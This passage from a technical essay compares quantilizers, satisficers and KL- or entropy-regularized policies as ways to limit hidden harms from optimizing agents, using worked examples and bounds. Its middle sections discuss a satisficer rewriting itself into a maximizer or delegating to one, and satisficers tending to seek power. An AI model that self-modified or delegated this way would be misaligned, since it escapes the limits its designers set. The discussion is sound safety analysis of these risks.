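When draws tie, the searcher may have to accept only some of them. At the trading desk, selling puts (base probability 0.1) ranks first and picking shares (0.3) ranks second. A searcher that accepts both is a 0.4-quantilizer and sells puts a quarter of the time. To be a 0.2-quantilizer, it has to accept every draw of puts but only one in three draws of shares.

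MIRI's statement is therefore true of Simon's procedure under two conditions. First, the search order must follow γ. A planning program that starts from the most aggressive strategies and works down will take x = 1 at once, whatever its threshold. People probably meet this condition roughly without trying, since familiar options tend to come to mind first, but a machine searches in that order only if someone designs it to.

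The second condition is that the threshold must be a rank, such as the top tenth of strategies, rather than a fixed return. Managers who fix the fraction q know in advance that the searcher's expected loss can be at most 1/q times that of the human traders. Suppose they instead ask for any strategy with an expected return of 15%. In a good year, one in ten of the strategies that the traders would use might reach it, which makes the searcher a 0.1-quantilizer, with an expected loss at most ten times theirs. In a bad year only one in a million might, and the searcher keeps drawing until it finds one, so its expected loss could be a million times theirs. Strategies that still meet the target in a bad year are also more likely to resemble the fund in Lo's simulation, whose profits came from a risk that barely affected its score.

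Stirling, Goodrich and Packard also object that a fixed level is hard to set well without first exploring what is possible. A level that is too low sacrifices performance, and one that is too high leaves no acceptable option. A quantilizer avoids the second problem by using a rank instead, since every distribution has a top tenth. But if the options are poor, the top tenth may be poor too. A satisficer would then keep looking or give up, while a quantilizer would still pick from that tenth.

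### What it costs to look

Simon's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find, which works against the rank condition. A program that can draw a million candidates a second will nearly always find satisfactory options easily, so its aspiration level will keep rising and it will accept a smaller and smaller fraction of γ.

A searcher that optimizes with search costs counted shows the effect in numbers. Suppose it pays a price s for every draw from γ. Accepting only the top fraction q takes 1/q draws on average, so its expected net payoff is

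E[U] − s/q.

The quantilizer's guaranteed payoff in Taylor's game against an adversary is

E[U] − k/q.

The formulas are identical except that k replaces s, so an agent guarding against an average hidden cost of k should be exactly as selective as one that incurs a cost of k for every look. On the unit interval, the searcher's best q is therefore √(2s). In the worst case, it is as if the quantilizer incurred the hidden cost of every action it considered, including those it rejected.

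Better hardware lowers s, the penalty for each draw, but doesn't change k. If s falls from 0.001 to one billionth, the searcher's best q falls from 0.045 to about 0.000045. Its expected score rises from 0.978 to 0.99998, but with k still at 0.001, its possible hidden loss rises from 0.022 to about 22. Quantilization is meant for this situation, in which an agent that stops early only because of the penalty on searching loses its restraint as its hardware improves.

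### A satisficer that builds a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raised what became the standard objection to satisficing as a safety measure. In his example, a satisficer's goal is an expected nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure of having made ten. Armstrong argued that if the satisficer can rewrite its own code, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to meet that goal. A maximizer of the same utility function achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position. When a plan is complicated and rewriting is simple, the satisficer can leave the planning to the maximizer it becomes.

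A commenter gave an example where a satisficer's only good strategy is to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down for ten. She knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would hold out for ten and so expect nine on average, so Sally rewrites herself as one. Another reader noted that she could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance instead of deciding move by move. Armstrong thought this made matters worse, since such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in this game.

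Several readers asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its level would change anything. Armstrong correctly answered that becoming a maximizer also reaches the level. This shows that the change is acceptable but not that the agent will make it, so the "want" in the title is too strong outside cases like Sally's. One commenter suggested that the more basic problem is that nobody has specified how a satisficer chooses between two ways of reaching its goal. Defining a set of acceptable actions doesn't settle this, and the set may well include building a separate maximizer that keeps maximizing after the satisficer has reached its level.

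MIRI replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If handing a decision to a maximizer is very unlikely under γ, a quantilizer will avoid doing so, even if this would raise its expected score. The density cap limits how strongly it avoids this. If delegation has probability δ under γ and scores higher than anything else, a q-quantilizer still delegates with probability δ/q, or always if q is no larger than δ.

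| q | Delegation is one in a million under γ | Delegation is one in twenty under γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | always |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | always |
| 0.000001 | always | always |

The reply holds for moderate q and a γ that almost never delegates. It weakens as q falls, and designers would want a small q for exactly the tasks that people rarely manage themselves, where a maximizer's help would also raise the score most. The right-hand column is plausible, because people already hand scheduling, routing and portfolio problems to optimization software, and a γ that copies them closely will do the same. A γ that rarely delegates to a dangerous maximizer would protect the agent, but nobody can infer how rare such delegation is from the overall rate of delegation.

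The bound on expected loss covers delegation like any other action, as long as k includes the harm delegation causes. A delegation that occurs once in a million decisions and causes a loss of 1,000 adds 0.001 to k. But a record of 100,000 human decisions would most likely contain no such case, so an estimate of k from that record would miss the 0.001.

Power-seeking is a concern for both rules. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that, for most utility functions, satisficers tend to choose options that keep more outcomes within reach, and it applies the same kind of analysis to quantilizers. In quantilizers, though, any such tendency must depend on the base distribution, because the density cap holds for every utility function.

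### Aiming at a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that resemble satisficers, but they were motivated by Taylor's worry instead of Simon's. In the introduction to their series of posts *Aspiration-based designs* (2024), they doubt that anyone can write down a function that is safe to maximize. They instead give the agent an "aspiration", a constraint on what it should bring about. In the simplest version, set out in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the agent has to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target.

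*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. A shopping robot might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. As in Simon's comparison of jobs, the method needs no exchange rate between the quantities. Given a model of the environment, the algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the permitted range if that is possible.

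When the target concerns a single quantity, the agent picks one action freely and a second whose value is on the other side of the target, then randomizes between them so that the average meets the target. If the target is 0.7 and the two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.4, the agent takes the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. After each step, it works out what the remaining steps must deliver. Planning step by step keeps the computation manageable, whereas a naive quantilizer would have to rank complete policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of situations.

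Dima and colleagues' agent starts as a satisficer when it is instructed to achieve at least some amount. But the algorithm shifts and shrinks the permitted range to fit what each later action can reach, so the top of the range may drop below the maximum. They conclude that their agent avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would. Quantilization is not a special case of their algorithm, but the algorithm would produce it for a single quantity if it passed the range forward in a different way.

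An agent can meet a target for expected score and still incur a large hidden cost. On the unit interval, it can achieve an expected score of exactly 0.5, the same as imitating γ, by playing x = 0 half the time and x = 1 the other half. If x = 1 has a hidden cost of a million, the expected hidden cost is half a million. Any protection has to come from how the agent chooses among the options that meet the target. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing partly at random, by analogy with quantilizers, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. They also suggest favouring actions that keep the KL divergence from a default policy low, where the default might be learned from watching people. Like quantilization, this uses a trusted distribution, but only as one consideration among several and with no cap on the density ratio.

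Armstrong's objection applies to these agents too. The introduction to the series acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might delegate the maximizing to others, and that a ban on maximizing would have to cover delegation too. The project has set the problem aside for now.

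## KL-regularized and entropy-regularized control

A KL-regularized agent maximizes its expected score minus β times the KL divergence of its policy from a base distribution. Its best policy, the exponential tilt, multiplies each action's base probability by exp(U(a)/β), where U(a) is the action's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Control engineers, roboticists and theorists of human choice were using this policy before Taylor proposed quantilization. They wanted faster computation, steadier learning, wider exploration or a model of limited thinking, and none of these purposes requires a trusted base distribution.

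### Deriving the exponential tilt

The agent chooses a policy π to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(a)U(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/γ(a)),

where β is a positive number in the same units as the score. Since U(a) equals β ln exp(U(a)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / [γ(a) exp(U(a)/β)] ).

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β, except that the terms γ(a) exp(U(a)/β) don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum. Dividing each term by Z gives a proper distribution:

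π*(a) = γ(a) exp(U(a)/β) / Z.

Substituting Zπ*(a) for γ(a) exp(U(a)/β) then gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses this argument to solve control problems. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies the same result to language models.

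The effect of β is easiest to see by comparing two actions that both have nonzero base probability:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (γ(a)/γ(b)) × exp((U(a) − U(b))/β).

As β grows towards infinity, the exponential approaches 1 and the agent imitates γ. As β shrinks towards zero, the ratio grows without limit whenever a scores higher than b, so all the probability moves to the highest-scoring actions with nonzero probability under γ. At intermediate values, raising an action's score by β multiplies its probability relative to the others by e (about 2.7).

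On the unit interval with β = 0.1, the policy's density at x is exp(10x)/Z, where Z is about 2,203. The density rises from 0.00045 at x = 0 to 10 at x = 1. The agent picks an action from the top tenth of the interval 63% of the time and from the bottom half 0.7% of the time.

| β | Expected U | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (imitation) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
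| 1 | 0.582 | 1.58 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 10 | 1.303 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 100 | 3.605 |
| Zero (maximization) | 1 | infinite | infinite |

### A slope instead of a cutoff

The 0.1-quantilizer also has a maximum density ratio of 10, but its expected score is 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the tilt. Its density is 10 across the whole top tenth, whereas the tilt reaches 10 only at x = 1 and leaves some probability on lower actions.

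An agent can sample from the tilt as it would from a quantilizer, by drawing actions from γ until it accepts one. With β = 0.1, it accepts a draw x with probability exp((x − 1)/0.1), so it accepts 0.9 about 37% of the time and 0.5 about 0.7% of the time. It needs ten draws on average, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer. The exponential is never zero, so the tilt can select any action in the base distribution, while the quantilizer never selects one from the bottom 90%.

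A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, while the tilt also depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose the trading desk's score is 0 for holding the index fund, 0.1 for picking shares and 0.2 for selling puts. With β = 0.1, the tilt holds the fund 28% of the time, picks shares 38% of the time and sells puts 34% of the time. If the score for selling puts rises to 0.5, the tilt sells puts 91% of the time. The 0.2-quantilizer sells puts half the time in both cases, because the ranking hasn't changed. Ignoring the size of the gap wastes information if the gap is real, but it helps if the score for selling puts is too high.

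For the same reason, a value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the score. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a learning algorithm for simulated robots, points out that multiplying the rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing the temperature, its name for β, by that constant. If the desk's managers start writing returns as percentages and leave β at 0.1, the agent will sell puts practically every time. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the agent's behavior.

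Choosing q fixes the largest density ratio in advance, but choosing β does not. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies this ratio for language models, where it indicates how many answers one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. The paper compares the ratio with exp(R/β), where rewards run from 0 to R. The ratio can't exceed this value, because Z is at least 1 when no reward is negative.

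With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that ceiling is about 22,000, far above the ratio of 10 on the unit interval. The tilt comes close to the ceiling when high scores are rare. If one action in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0, the tilt takes the rare action about 2% of the time, more than 21,000 times as often as γ does. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it once in 100,000 decisions.

### Making control problems solvable

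Optimal control studies how to steer a system over time at the lowest total cost. When noise disturbs the system, finding the best plan means solving a nonlinear differential equation, which quickly becomes unmanageable numerically as the number of variables grows. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (Kappen, 2005) shows that taking a logarithm makes the equation linear for problems where the control acts linearly on the system and its cost rises with the square of the effort and is lower in exactly the directions where the noise is stronger. The solution can then be estimated by simulating the system many times without control, weighting each path by exp(−cost/λ) and taking the average. The constant λ, which links the noise to the cost of control, acts as a temperature.

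One of Kappen's examples is a drunken spider that can get home by crossing a lake on a narrow bridge or by walking around it. The bridge is shorter, so a sober spider should cross it. A drunk one sways at random and may fall in, so it should walk around.

Kappen's formula penalizes effort rather than KL divergence, but Todorov showed that the two penalties are the same. Over a short time step h, noise spreads the system's next position into a bell curve of known width. Pushing with force u shifts the curve without changing its shape, and the KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted curves is hu²/(2σ²), where σ is the noise strength. This equals the quadratic penalty on the push. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits a 2012 paper by Theodorou and Todorov with a further derivation of the connection.

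Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) starts from the KL divergence itself. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and their divergence from the "passive dynamics", which is how the system behaves if left alone, is added to the cost. His later paper illustrates this with a fair coin, with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone has an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing tails avoids that cost but adds a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693. The total is lowest, at 0.38, when the coin is biased to land heads 27% of the time. This is the exponential tilt of a fair coin with β = 1.

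The advantage appears when a problem has many steps. Let v be the lowest total cost remaining from a given state, and z = exp(−v). Then z in each state is exp(−cost of that state) times the average z of the next states under the passive dynamics. These equations are linear, so standard matrix methods can solve them without searching over actions. Todorov used them to find shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, about five times as fast as with conventional dynamic programming.

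The passive dynamics in that example are a random walk from router to router, which is a poor way to send data. The KL term also distorts the path lengths, so Todorov set the cost of each step so high that the term had little effect, then rounded down to recover the exact lengths. To solve conventional decision problems, he calculated passive dynamics that would reproduce their costs. On a machine-repair problem, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimum, while random decisions were 64% worse. In both applications, he chose the base distribution for mathematical convenience.

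### Learning in small steps

If an agent learning from recorded experience switches at once to the action with the best record, it may settle on one that was merely lucky and stop gathering evidence about the others. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) address this by choosing each new policy to maximize expected reward while limiting its KL divergence from the observed data. They warn that too large a step can destroy the policy.

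In one test, a simulated robot learned which table-tennis stroke to play. When it started from a policy that hit the ball about 24% of the time, its hit rate quickly got stuck at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached up to 59%. The starting policy therefore affects how well the robot learns, but the method doesn't keep the learned policy close to it.

When the method runs repeatedly, each update can use the previous policy as its base distribution. In a problem with a single decision, tilting by exp(U/β) n times multiplies the original probabilities by exp(nU/β), which is the same as tilting once with β/n. Ten updates with β = 1 therefore produce the same policy as one update with β = 0.1, and a thousand produce the same policy as one with β = 0.001. A fixed limit on the size of each step doesn't prevent this drift, because it only keeps the agent near its most recent policy,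 which may be far from the original distribution.

### Entropy and the uniform base distribution

With a uniform γ over n actions, where the KL divergence is ln n minus the entropy H(π), the KL-regularized objective becomes

expected U + βH(π) − β ln n.

The last term is constant, so the agent maximizes expected reward plus β times entropy, which is the objective in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The base probabilities cancel, so the policy is proportional to exp(U(a)/β).

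Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used this distribution to model how people choose routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used recordings of 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh, to infer how the drivers weighed time, road type and turns. Many distributions over routes fit such data equally well, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preferences that the data don't support. In their model, routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. On trips not used to fit the model, its most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for predicting the fastest route.

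In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) used entropy to train simulated swimming and walking robots to find many ways of doing a task instead of only the best one. Such a robot explores more widely, and its policy is a better starting point for learning a specialized skill. A year later, Haarnoja and colleagues published the soft actor-critic algorithm, which uses entropy to encourage exploration and keep training stable. They also cite earlier work by Ziebart on robustness to errors in the agent's model.

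None of this requires trusting the uniform distribution. For a walking robot, that distribution means random commands to the joints, which may well make the robot fall. At the trading desk, it means selling puts a third of the time, which raises the average hidden cost from the human traders' 0.1 to 0.33. A limit relative to that baseline would still hold, but it would be of little use unless random behaviour was already safe.

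The uniform distribution also depends on how the options are divided. Listing a thousand ways of selling puts as separate options raises their combined uniform share from 1/3 to 1,000/1,002, while the human traders' share stays at 10%. Ziebart and colleagues give a similar example with three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turn. A model that assigns probabilities to whole routes gives each 1/3, while one that assigns them turn by turn gives 1/2 to the separate route and 1/4 to each of the others.

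The base distribution is also uniform on the unit interval, but only because x ranks actions by what a trusted source would do. When entropy is measured over x, an entropy bonus gives the same policy as a KL penalty, and both depend on the trusted source, whereas an entropy bonus over the original list of actions does not.

### A price on information

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the tilt from physics. Using a piston to confine a single gas molecule to a fraction p of a box's volume takes work proportional to −ln p. They treat a decision as the same kind of change, from the agent's prior behaviour to its final choice. They assume that the cost of this change depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less likely events. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions,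 and averaging the extra cost over the agent's choices gives a multiple of the KL divergence.

Here β is the amount of expected utility the agent gives up per unit of information. (Ortega and Braun use the same letter for its inverse.) The agent maximizes when β is zero and acts on its prior as β goes to infinity. This is a theory of agents with limited resources, like Simon's, and Ortega and Braun connect the two by imagining an agent that draws options at random and keeps the best one until its resources run out. They prove that, on a finite list, the tilt becomes exponentially close to the best of N draws as N and 1/β grow together. Both rules end up at the best option in that limit, so little follows about moderate values. On the unit interval, the best of N draws and the tilt are similar even at N = 1/β = 10, with expected scores of 0.909 and 0.900, but only because the score there rises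 linearly. The best of ten draws depends only on how the options rank, as a quantilizer does, while the tilt also depends on how far apart their scores are.

The KL penalty also grows much more slowly than the number of draws needed when sampling options one at a time. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q of γ takes 1/q draws on average but gives a KL divergence of only ln(1/q). Going from the top tenth to the top millionth raises the average number of draws from ten to a million, while the KL penalty rises from 2.3β to 13.8β. Ortega and Braun leave open how this penalty relates to the time and memory that real algorithms use.

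Their base distribution represents what the agent would do without deliberating, which can as easily be a bad habit as a good one. Better hardware would make information easier to process, just as it would make search easier, and so move the agent further from the base distribution.

### A penalty, a limit and a bonus

Instead of penalizing KL divergence with a fixed coefficient β, an agent can maximize expected score subject to a hard limit on the divergence, as in relative entropy policy search. If the limit binds, the solution is again an exponential tilt of the base distribution, with β set so that the divergence equals the limit. On the unit interval, a limit of 1.303 nats therefore gives the same policy as a penalty with β = 0.1.

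A fixed penalty and a hard limit on divergence respond differently when the scores change. If every score becomes ten times as large, an agent with a fixed penalty of β = 0.1 acts as it would have with β = 0.01 before the change, and its divergence rises from 1.303 to 3.605 nats. Under the hard limit, β rises to 1 and the policy stays the same. A hard limit can also be too loose. Always selling puts diverges from the human traders by 2.303 nats, so any higher limit permits it.

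A hard KL limit and a density cap both restrict how far the agent strays, but the tilt gets the highest score for a given KL divergence and the quantilizer for a given density cap. The 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 2.303 nats, an expected score of 0.95 and a largest density ratio of 10. A tilt with the same divergence has β of about 0.037 and scores 0.963, but its largest density ratio is 27. KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest density ratio both belong to the family of Rényi divergences, the latter as a limiting case. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) extended Todorov's linear methods from KL divergence to other members of this family.

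The third form adds a bonus for actions that are likely under the base distribution, so the agent maximizes the expected value of U(a) + β ln γ(a). It resembles the KL penalty because that penalty contains the same term:

−β KL(π‖γ) = β Σ π(a) ln γ(a) + βH(π).

Because the bonus leaves out the entropy, each action has a fixed value that doesn't depend on how often the agent takes it, so it is optimal to always take the action with the highest value. With β = 0.1 and trading-desk scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, those values are −0.051 for the index fund, −0.020 for shares and −0.030 for puts, and the agent always picks shares. On the unit interval, ln γ is zero everywhere, so the bonus has no effect and the agent always plays x = 1, as a maximizer does.

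Carey objects to mixed objectives of this kind because they tend to settle on one fixed action, which can do unlimited hidden harm. The objection is correct for the likelihood bonus but doesn't apply to a KL penalty on a randomized policy, since always choosing a single point on the interval would make the penalty infinite.

But the policy must be able to randomize. On a finite list, a policy that always takes action a has a KL divergence of −ln γ(a), so if designers allow only deterministic policies, the penalty is equivalent to the bonus β ln γ(a). A programming error can have the same effect. Korbak and colleagues show that the KL penalty can be written as an adjustment to the reward for each output, β ln γ(a) − β ln π(a). If the code omits the second term, the agent has no incentive to randomize.

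## What each rule guarantees against unmeasured losses

A limit on how much a policy differs from the base distribution γ also limits its expected hidden cost, but only if the designers know something about the cost function c. With a density cap, they need only the average of c under γ. With a limit on chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average squared density ratio, they need the average of c². With a limit on KL divergence, they need the average of an exponential of c. The last two averages depend heavily on rare, large costs, which are the hardest to estimate from records of ordinary behaviour.

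### Three limits and what each assumes

Let w(a) = π(a)/γ(a) be the density ratio. The policy's expected cost is then an average under γ:

Σ π(a)c(a) = E_γ[w c].

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of products, bounds this by a measure of the size of w times a measure of the size of c. The more strictly w is limited, the less the designers need to know about c. If w never exceeds 1/q, the average of c is enough, which gives Taylor's bound of k/q. If the limit is on the average of w², the inequality becomes

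E_γ[w c] ≤ √E_γ[w²] × √E_γ[c²].

The chi-squared divergence χ² is E_γ[w²] − 1, so the expected cost is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square cost.

The bound for KL divergence follows from the derivation of the exponential tilt. That derivation showed that no policy's expected score, minus β times its KL divergence, exceeds β ln E_γ[exp(U/β)]. The same is true of any function in place of U, including c, and any positive number s in place of β:

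E_π[c] ≤ s KL(π‖γ) + s ln E_γ[exp(c/s)].

*Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) collects bounds of this type, which limit an average under one distribution using an average under another and a divergence between the two. It calls the KL version the Donsker-Varadhan representation.

The last column of this table gives the largest loss that an action with a base probability of one in a million could cause under each assumption.

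| Limit on the policy | Assumption about c under γ | Bound on expected cost | Largest cost of a one-in-a-million action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 1/q | Average of c at most 1 | 1/q | 1,000,000 |
| χ² at most D | Average of c² at most 1 | √(1 + D) | 1,000 |
| KL at most D | Average of exp(c) at most 2 | D + ln 2 | 13.8 |

Rockafellar (2018), in *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis*, describes the same trade-off in finance. Allowing every loss with a finite average requires bounded density ratios, a restriction he calls severe, while allowing every density ratio requires bounded losses. He chooses the middle case, where the squares of the loss and the density ratio both have finite averages. Statisticians do something similar when they bound a predictor's error on new data. Such bounds usually contain a KL divergence, but *User-friendly introduction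 to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) gives one with a chi-squared divergence for losses known only to have a finite variance.

A policy with a small KL divergence can still have a much higher expected cost. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one event from 0.000001 to 0.01 and scales everything else down slightly. Its KL divergence is 0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or about 0.082 nats, less than a quarter of the trading agent's 0.347. But if all the hidden cost falls on that event, the expected cost rises 10,000-fold. If the event's cost is 1,000, for example, the expected cost rises from k = 0.001 to 10.

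Rarer events can make the expected loss much larger. If the event has a base probability of one in a billion and a loss of a million, k is still 0.001, but a policy with the same KL divergence of 0.082 nats can have an expected loss of about 5,600. So k and the KL divergence together do not bound the expected loss. Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to such events. It is about 100 in the one-in-a-million example, compared with 9 for a 0.1-quantilizer.

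### The bound that a KL penalty does give

A KL-regularized agent chooses the exponential tilt, not an arbitrary policy with a small divergence. If scores span a range R, the tilt's density ratio never exceeds exp(R/β), so the agent's expected cost is at most k × exp(R/β) for every non-negative cost function c. Like the quantilizer's bound, this one is finite and requires no information about c beyond its average.

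This bound is usually much looser than necessary, because the tilt comes close to it only when high scores are rare. On the unit interval with β = 0.1, the largest density ratio is 10, so the tilt's expected cost is at most 0.01, the same as the 0.1-quantilizer's. But if the one-in-a-million event scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a tilt with β = 0.108 selects that event with probability 0.01, which is the policy in the counterexample.

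That policy is also a quantilizer, with q = 0.0001. When a score has only two values, tilting and quantilizing produce the same set of policies, because a quantilizer divides probability among tied actions in proportion to γ. The rules then differ only in whether designers choose q or β, and designers who choose β must also find out how rare a high score is to work out the density ratio.

Designers can estimate the tilt's largest density ratio by sampling from γ. The ratio is exp(U_max/β)/Z, where U_max is the highest possible score and Z is the average of exp(U/β) under γ. If the sample contains none of the rare high scores, the estimate of Z will be too low and the estimated ratio too high, which makes the estimate cautious. Designers could then raise β until the ratio meets their chosen density cap.

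This argument holds for the exact tilt and a bounded score. A trained policy that approximates the tilt may have a small average log ratio and still take some harmful action thousands of times as often as γ does.

### Four rules on the unit interval

The table compares the quantilizer and the tilt with two other rules. The first is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n draws from γ. The second maximizes the expected score minus a multiple of the chi-squared divergence. The second rule's density on the unit interval is zero up to some point and then rises linearly, so it has a cutoff like the quantilizer and a slope like the tilt.

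For the last column, each rule uses the setting that maximizes its expected U minus k times its largest density ratio, with k = 0.001.

| Rule | Expected U at a density cap of 10 | Expected U at a KL divergence of 2.30 | Largest density ratio at that divergence | Best guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 0.950 | 0.950 | 10 | 0.955 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.933 | 0.960 | 16 | 0.948 |
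| Best of n draws | 0.909 | 0.963 | 26 | 0.938 |
| Exponential tilt | 0.900 | 0.963 | 27 | 0.937 |

No rule outscores the quantilizer under a density cap, so the quantilizer has the best guarantee when designers know only k. Its advantage over the tilt here is only 0.018, and a poor choice of β lowers the tilt's guarantee by much more. With β = 0.01 instead of the best value, 0.032, the tilt guarantees 0.89, and with β = 0.001 it guarantees slightly less than zero.

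Best-of-n sampling comes very close to the tilt in every column. Language model developers use it widely and often plot a model's reward against its KL divergence from the original model. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that ln n − (n − 1)/n, a formula commonly used in such plots as the exact divergence of best-of-n sampling, is only an upper limit. For a fair coin where heads scores higher, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

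The formula is accurate when every output is so unlikely that the n draws almost never contain a repeat. The trading desk has only three options, so the formula overstates its KL divergence. The best of ten draws is to sell puts with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, which gives a density ratio of 6.5. The actual divergence is 1.24 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.40.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the best of n draws beats a single draw from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time. On the unit interval the score is a rank, so a policy's expected U is also its win rate against γ. The best of ten draws wins 10/11 of the time, or 90.9%, which is the most the bound allows. The 0.1-quantilizer wins 95% of the time under the same density cap.

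*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that best-of-n sampling and the tilt become close as outputs get longer and n grows exponentially with their length. The two methods can also be identical for a fixed n. If the score U is β(n − 1) ln x plus a constant, then exp(U/β) and the density of the best of n draws are both proportional to xⁿ⁻¹. The match is not exact with a finite vocabulary.

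### A different adversary for each rule

In Taylor's second derivation, the quantilizer is the best policy against an adversary who can impose any non-negative hidden cost averaging at most k. The tilt has a similar interpretation. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that maximizing expected score minus a KL penalty is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary subtracts a cost from each action's score but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with those costs.

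Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the penalty into a limit. The adversary may choose any cost function that satisfies

E_γ[exp(c/β)] ≤ 1,

and the most it can take from a policy π is β KL(π‖γ). The KL-regularized objective is therefore the lowest expected true utility that the policy can have against this adversary. Taylor's objective, expected U minus k times the largest density ratio, is the same kind of quantity for the other adversary.

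The two sets of cost functions differ greatly for rare actions. Taylor's adversary with k = 0.001 can impose a cost of 1,000 on a one-in-a-million action. The KL adversary with β = 0.1 can impose only about 0.92 on it, even if it makes every other action 0.001 better than its score. The KL adversary has to improve some actions to harm others, because a cost function that is never negative and sometimes positive would push the average of exp(c/β) above its limit of 1.

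In one example from Brekelmans and colleagues, an agent in a grid world gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water.

On the unit interval, the KL adversary with β = 0.1 subtracts x − 0.770 from the utility of action x. The best action loses 0.230 and the worst gains 0.770, so every action has a true utility of 0.770. Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary always makes the agent indifferent in this way. With k = 0.001, Taylor's adversary can lower every score above 0.955 to 0.955 and leave the rest unchanged. The agent is then indifferent only among the top 4.5% of actions, the ones the best quantilizer uses.

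The largest loss in that second case is only 0.045. Even if designers knew that no action's hidden loss exceeded 0.045, they couldn't guarantee more than 0.955, so the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't depend on implausibly large losses.

Knowing more about the distribution of costs can improve the guarantee. Suppose hidden costs are never negative and the average of exp(c/0.01) is at most 1.1. The average cost is then at most 0.00095, and from that bound alone a quantilizer could guarantee 0.956. The best policy under the full assumption combines a tilt with β = 0.01 and a quantilizer's cutoff at the top 2.6% of actions, and it guarantees 0.974. The tilt without a cutoff is best only when scores can also be too low.

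*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a general version of these results. Whenever an agent maximizes expected reward minus a convex penalty, its policy also maximizes expected reward, without the penalty, for a reward chosen by an adversary. Taylor's penalty, k times the largest density ratio, is convex, so the theorem covers it too. In the example, the quantilizer with q = 0.045 maximizes a reward equal to x up to 0.955 and constant above that. According to *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026), the type of penalty determines the shape of the set of changes the adversary can make, and β determines the size of that set.

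Rockafellar gives the matching risk formulas. A density cap corresponds to the superquantile (also called conditional value-at-risk), the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. KL divergence corresponds to the logarithm of an average exponential. Designers who know the whole distribution of the unmeasured loss c under γ can use the first formula to tighten Taylor's bound. A policy with a density cap of 1/q has an expected loss no greater than the average loss of the most harmful fraction q of γ. If every action has an unmeasured loss of 0.001, that average is 0.001, whereas Taylor's bound, k/q, is 0.01 when q = 0.1.

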